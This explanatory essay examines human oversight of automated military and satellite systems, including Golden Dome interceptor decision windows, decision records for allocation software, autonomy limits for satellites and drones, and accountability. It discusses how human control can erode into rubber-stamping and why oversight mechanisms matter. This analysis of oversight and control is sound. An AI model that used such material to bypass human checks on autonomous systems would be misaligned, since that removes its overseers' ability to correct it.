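In 35 seconds, an officer already watching the screen could stop a shot or check a single launch against a second sensor, but she could not telephone the president. In 155 seconds, a well-rehearsed team could probably approve one engagement after a short call. But if 100 missiles are launched together, a team handling them one at a time has about a second and a half for each, so in practice it can only approve or stop the defence as a whole.

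Every second a person takes to decide also shortens the interceptor's reach. In the three-minute case, if nobody deliberates, the interceptor has 115 seconds to fly and can reach a missile 575 km away. If an officer takes 30 seconds, it can reach only 425 km. The area within range shrinks by about 45 per cent, and the Pentagon would need roughly 83 per cent more interceptors in orbit to cover the same ground. Whoever decides how many interceptors to buy therefore partly decides how long a person will have to think. Because the programme has to prove affordable, there will be pressure to cut that time to zero.

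Before an attack, people still have time to decide which regions the system may fire over, what evidence it needs, how many interceptors to fire at each missile and how many to hold back. They can exempt a satellite launch that another country has announced, although an unannounced one would look much like a missile. A long-range missile coasts for perhaps 20 minutes after its engines stop, so an officer could approve individual shots in that phase, at least in a small attack.

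### Who turns up the automation

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a conference on 14 September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation." Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, wants a network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación.

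Gopalaswamy and Dant compare Guetlein's description to a slider. They ask who moves it, which engagements the software would then take on its own, and what would happen if an enemy had learned what moves the slider. They still call the programme the right one.

A surprise attack makes the question harder, because it would come in peacetime, when a person has to approve each shot. An officer could use her 35 seconds to release the whole defence with one decision. If the software moved the slider itself after counting enough launches, a wrong classification like the one behind the Tornado's loss in 2003 would also remove from the decision the person who might have noticed the mistake.

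Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's Home Front Command as a model. Its sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection, without human approval, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Golden Dome could usefully copy the rehearsals. But a false interception could destroy another country's crewed rocket, whereas a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

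It is more worrying that they found contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none so far for the software rule that connects a sensor to an interceptor. They want the government to specify that software separately and hire a neutral integrator, so that no single contractor controls it. Otherwise, engineers at several companies may settle parts of the rule while designing their own hardware. They write from an industry point of view, and integrators would presumably benefit from this proposal.

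The interceptors are weapons, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomy applies to them. Interceptors that fired without human approval would probably need senior review or a waiver, because the directive's exemption for local defence would hardly cover defending a whole country. Satellites that only carry data would need neither.

### What *Decisions without deciders* proposes

*Decisions without deciders*, published in The Space Review in August 2026, is mainly about this omission. The essay calls the software that shares out satellite services "the allocation layer" and predicts that many decisions in a crisis will happen there. In *Golden domes, fragile firms*, written for The Space Review in March, Gopalaswamy and Dant imagine such a crisis over Iran, with governments, aid organisations and energy companies competing for satellite capacity.

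Golden Dome could produce a similar contest. During an attack, it might depend on a commercial relay satellite that cannot carry all the tracking data on top of its civilian traffic. An allocation rule would then determine whether the network drops an airline's data, a hospital's data or the track of the fortieth missile.

The essay accepts that people cannot approve each allocation. It proposes that the Pentagon put three requirements in its contracts, which it already has the power to do. Every system that allocates critical services would have to produce a decision record, and bidders would have to demonstrate it before the Pentagon accepted delivery. The essay argues that companies build what a specification requires, and that a feature doesn't help a bid if nobody scores it. The timing is good because Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, is writing Golden Dome's requirements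 this year. The fourth test in the interceptor competition would be a good opportunity to check that the records exist.

The government would also negotiate a priority scheme with satellite companies in peacetime, setting the tiers, the conditions for overriding them, and compensation for "commercial parties who lose revenue" because of a priority order. An operator or an airline would do better under this scheme than under the existing statutes. But a public hospital that spends $200,000 diverting patients has lost no revenue, so on a literal reading it would still get nothing. The intended compensation may be broader, since the essay also mentions compensating "a party that went dark".

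The remaining requirement is a named authority, an office-holder who can order, override and answer for an allocation "under declared emergency conditions". Limiting this power to declared emergencies could remove much of its benefit. In the November earthquake, the satellite company's software cut off the hospital within 40 milliseconds, and a government may take hours to declare an emergency. The office-holder could then restore the link, but would have had no power over the rule when the software applied it. It would be better to give the office-holder that power all year, including the right to refuse a new version of the software.

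The essay leaves open who should hold the post, although its proposal depends on naming one person. It identifies three owners of the problem: the Pentagon's chief AI office, Space Systems Command, and the staff who write requirements for the combatant commands.

### A decision record, filled in

The Space Review calls for a record to contain at least what the system observed and how confident it was, its options and their scores, and the version of the model that was running. The contract requirement adds the authority for the act. An explanation that a second model writes afterwards does not qualify, because it may be plausible without being true.

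Suppose the satellite company had kept such a record during the earthquake, and its software had ranked the options by how much each would cost in refunds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 17 November, 19:41:07; completed in 40 milliseconds |
| Observed | Demand 138 units, capacity 100 |
| Confidence | Demand reading 99 per cent; cause: ordinary congestion 62 per cent, disaster 31 per cent, unknown 7 per cent |
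| Option A | Disconnect the cheapest tier in one region: frees 40 units, refunds $1,900 an hour |
| Option B | Slow every customer to 72 per cent of normal speed: frees 39 units, refunds $7,400 an hour |
| Option C | Borrow from the neighbouring beam: frees 25 units, not enough |
| Chosen | Option A, the cheapest that fits |
| Software | Allocation rule 6.3, in force since 14 March |
| Authority | Release signed by the vice-president for network operations; no government order in force |
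| Override | Duty engineer, about ten minutes; no alert sent |

Nothing malfunctioned. The software estimated a 31 per cent chance of disaster, but the rule did not use that figure. The company could have kept the hospital online by slowing everyone's connection, which would have cost another $5,500 an hour. The record does not identify the hospital, because the software's data showed only which tier it had bought. A reviewer would want to talk to whoever chose refunds as the score and to the vice-president who signed the release. Their reasons are not in the record, so the company would also have to keep its memos from March.

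A rule like this is easy to log. A learned model may go straight from traffic data to an allocation without comparing alternatives, which leaves no scores to record. The company would then need a different model, which is why the essay says engineers must design for the record from the start. It cites 2024 research on software that applies legal constraints and returns the options they permit. A constraint against disconnecting hospitals would have kept option A out of the ranking, provided someone had identified for the software which customers were hospitals.

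### Limits on the machine

A record helps only after the event. Other proposals restrict in advance what the machine may do.

In *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, published in The Space Review, Burak Oktenli imagines another spacecraft quickly approaching an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit. He wants Space Force doctrine to specify when a satellite may act alone, and manufacturers to build those limits into the hardware. A satellite that lost contact would record each decision in a tamper-proof log, which commanders would review once contact returned.

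He blames much of the problem on a "massive light-time delay", but that is wrong for satellites orbiting the Earth. A radio signal takes about 0.12 seconds to travel between the ground and geosynchronous orbit, so a warning and its reply take about a quarter of a second in total. People take much longer to recognise the threat and get permission to respond, and a military could shorten that time by letting a duty officer decide. Jamming is a better argument for his plan, because a jammed satellite may have no contact with anyone.

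The list of permitted acts matters more than the log. Suppose the doctrine lets an isolated satellite use up to 5 per cent of its fuel to dodge another spacecraft, but never approach or interfere with one. A review 40 minutes later is then probably good enough, because the most likely mistake is wasting some fuel. If the satellite may also disable the other spacecraft, the other country could retaliate before the review.

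Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, has a related idea for drones in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He thinks the war in Ukraine has made human approval of each strike unworkable as the main safeguard, because jamming cuts the operator's link and there are too many drones for people to watch. He writes that an operator who approves targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

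Under his plan, commanders divide the map into cells and set a temporary limit on drones' autonomy in each one. Testers certify how far each type of drone can be trusted. A drone might hunt tanks on its own between six and eight in the morning in a cell without civilians, but need a person's approval once it crosses into a cell with a hospital. The drone carries the map and a clock, so the limit works without a radio link. When the time runs out, the drone falls back to its most restrictive mode. Similarly, the captain of an Aegis warship already chooses a set of engagement rules instead of approving every intercept.

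An investigator could find out who classified each cell, when, and on what evidence. But a stretch of front 30 km long and 25 km deep contains 750 cells of one square kilometre. At one minute per cell, one person would need 12.5 hours to classify them all, so producing a new map every two hours would take seven people. Carey proposes making cells large enough for people to review them properly. Cells 3 km across would reduce the number to about 84, but a single hospital would then lower the ceiling for nine square kilometres. He would also welcome AI-drafted maps once AI classifies cells better than people do, as long as commanders make the final decision. However, a commander who approves 84 AI-drafted cells quickly may just be accepting the machine's judgment.

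Civilians can also walk into an "empty" cell at seven o'clock, and nobody could send a jammed drone an update before its window closed at eight. A shorter window would reduce the danger but require new maps more often.

Jesús Bernal Allende, a consultant, prefers certification. In an interview with Constellations, a magazine from the satellite technology company Kratos, he proposes that somebody certify a system's permitted acts before it operates, and that a public register list them. The operator would answer for the results of a certified act. It would be liable for an uncertified one even if the act turned out well, because other operators cannot plan around a satellite that improvises. In the earlier example of two satellites that both dodged upwards, either operator could have looked up the other's habits and programmed its own satellite to go down. (He uses the name of his own consulting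 firm, IURUS, for the register, so he has an interest in its adoption.)

### A signature for every refusal

The Pentagon has already tried naming the people responsible for decisions in one narrow area. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 gives each approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

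A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also drops a deputy general counsel from the process and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

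Inaction can be a risk. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them, but nobody had the authority to act.

As reported, though, the requirement applies only to refusals. An official must sign an explanation for refusing a laser but need not write anything comparable to approve one, even if it later blinds a pilot. Officials who have to justify only refusals will tend to approve. Hegseth could easily correct this by requiring signed reasons for approvals too.

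The same method would also suit satellite services. Each allocation rule could have an owner, customers who lost service could be owed an answer by a deadline, and anyone who refused to restore a hospital's link would have to sign a statement of the reason.

### The European comparison

An essay in The Space Review contrasts military systems with civilian ones in Europe, where the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires designs that let people understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A log of events need not include the score of every rejected option, so the essay's proposal to record those scores goes further than the Act.

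The essay wrongly gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties took full effect. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one for AI in products that have their own safety laws. So civilian practice in Europe is less far ahead than the essay suggests.

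The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a targeting system. A commercial network that serves both an army and hospitals is not exclusively military, but its bandwidth allocation software is not necessarily high-risk. The nearest high-risk category covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and software that allocates bandwidth under normal conditions may not be a safety component. Even if it were, a hospital could not use the Act's right to an explanation of a decision, because that right does not cover infrastructure systems.

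### Could anyone still stop it?

A named officer who can be reached by telephone could restore the hospital's link in ten minutes, but could do little about an interceptor that reaches its target in 80 seconds unless she had set the conditions for firing beforehand. INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, favours command systems that allow "human authority at machine speed", which in practice can only mean rules that people wrote beforehand.

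Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues for human oversight in place of control, partly because nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon is launched. This is too general, since some weapons let a supervisor abort, but it is true of Carey's jammed drone. The closest thing to an override there is the expiry time, and a bad map can do harm for up to two hours. Certification is even slower, since a regulator could withdraw a certificate after an accident but probably not during one.

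A defender of these plans could reasonably reply that a late override still protects the next person when a network makes the same kind of decision thousands of times a day. If the named authority learns at 19:51 that the rule ignores hospitals, she can suspend it before the first aftershock. This reply is weak for a missile shield that may fire once in 30 years, so the shield's officers would need to find their mistakes in exercises.

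### Keeping the rules secret

Publishing Golden Dome's rules would help an attacker. If the system needed two satellites to confirm a launch, the attacker would know to blind one. Bernal Allende wants more capable systems to be more transparent, especially near military functions, which is roughly the opposite of what any defence ministry would accept.

Civilian priorities are easier to disclose. The government already publishes the priority levels of its telephone repair scheme but keeps secret which lines are in the top levels. A satellite company could likewise publish that hospitals come before households without disclosing the army's share.

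The owners of a secret system still need good records. The Space Review accepts that a country may want rivals to be unsure of its intentions, but holds that its own officials should be able to tell why a system acted. If an interceptor destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying a weather satellite, American officials would have to work out what had happened, probably within the hour, and then persuade China that it was a mistake.

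The tamper-proof log that Oktenli wants would help with this. The system could compute a short code from each record and immediately send it to a neutral body. Nobody could reconstruct the record from the code, but if American officials later showed the record to Chinese officials, any alteration would produce a different code. The code would not prove that the sensors had been right or that the record was true when the system wrote it.

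Auditors also have no physical access to a satellite, and Loring counts this among the main gaps in governing AI in orbit. An inspector with a security clearance could instead run the same software on the ground with the recorded data.

### A name to blame

Suppose the Pentagon makes a colonel its named authority for satellite services. Before she arrived, a contractor trained the model that allocates those services, and during an attack it makes 1,000 allocations a second. She can switch the model off, but she cannot tell which allocation is bad. When one of them cuts off an ambulance service, she is the only person named in the record. Something like this nearly happened in 2003 to the Patriot director, whom a board wanted to reprimand after his order had an effect he did not intend.

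The best answer is to give the colonel enough authority to justify holding her responsible. She should be able to refuse a version of the software, order a test with a simulated earthquake, and object in writing. If a superior overrules her, the record should include the superior's name. The counter-drone memo's process for escalating disputes could be used for this. She would still be responsible for any rule she approved without reading.

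Carey's commander is in a somewhat better position because he classifies the cells himself. But he relies on the drone's certificate, and if testers approved it too leniently, they should bear most of the blame. Bernal Allende assigns liability less clearly. When two systems interpret a situation differently, he would place primary liability on "the system" whose interpretation did more harm and secondary liability on its operator. Software cannot pay damages or feel shame, so in practice the operator would bear both.

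### Who outside government could bring a challenge

Verdiesen treats accountability as explaining your actions to a forum that can hold you to account. In most of these plans, the forum is internal. Oktenli's logs go up the chain of command, the maps would mainly help a military investigator, and the counter-drone memo benefits commanders whose requests were refused. In the scheme from *Decisions without deciders*, a satellite company could claim compensation under its contract with the Pentagon, but the hospital has no such contract.

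Bernal Allende proposes an outside forum with jurisdiction over companies as well as states. He would start with a group of willing countries, because a few governments can hold up a comprehensive treaty. A company could avoid the forum by registering in a country outside the group, although the group could respond by closing its markets to companies that did.

A more modest remedy might be enough for the hospital, such as a compensation board with security clearances that could read the sealed record and order a payment without making the record public. American criminal courts already have procedures for handling classified evidence. The board would need only the few entries that show when the link went down, which customers lost it, and which tier the hospital was entitled to. It would not need to know how many missiles the network was tracking at the time.

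The military could object that claims reveal secrets even when the records stay sealed. If 40 hospitals in one province file on the same morning, an enemy learns roughly where the network ran short of capacity. The board could reduce that risk by waiting a year to publish its awards and paying the hospitals in the meantime.
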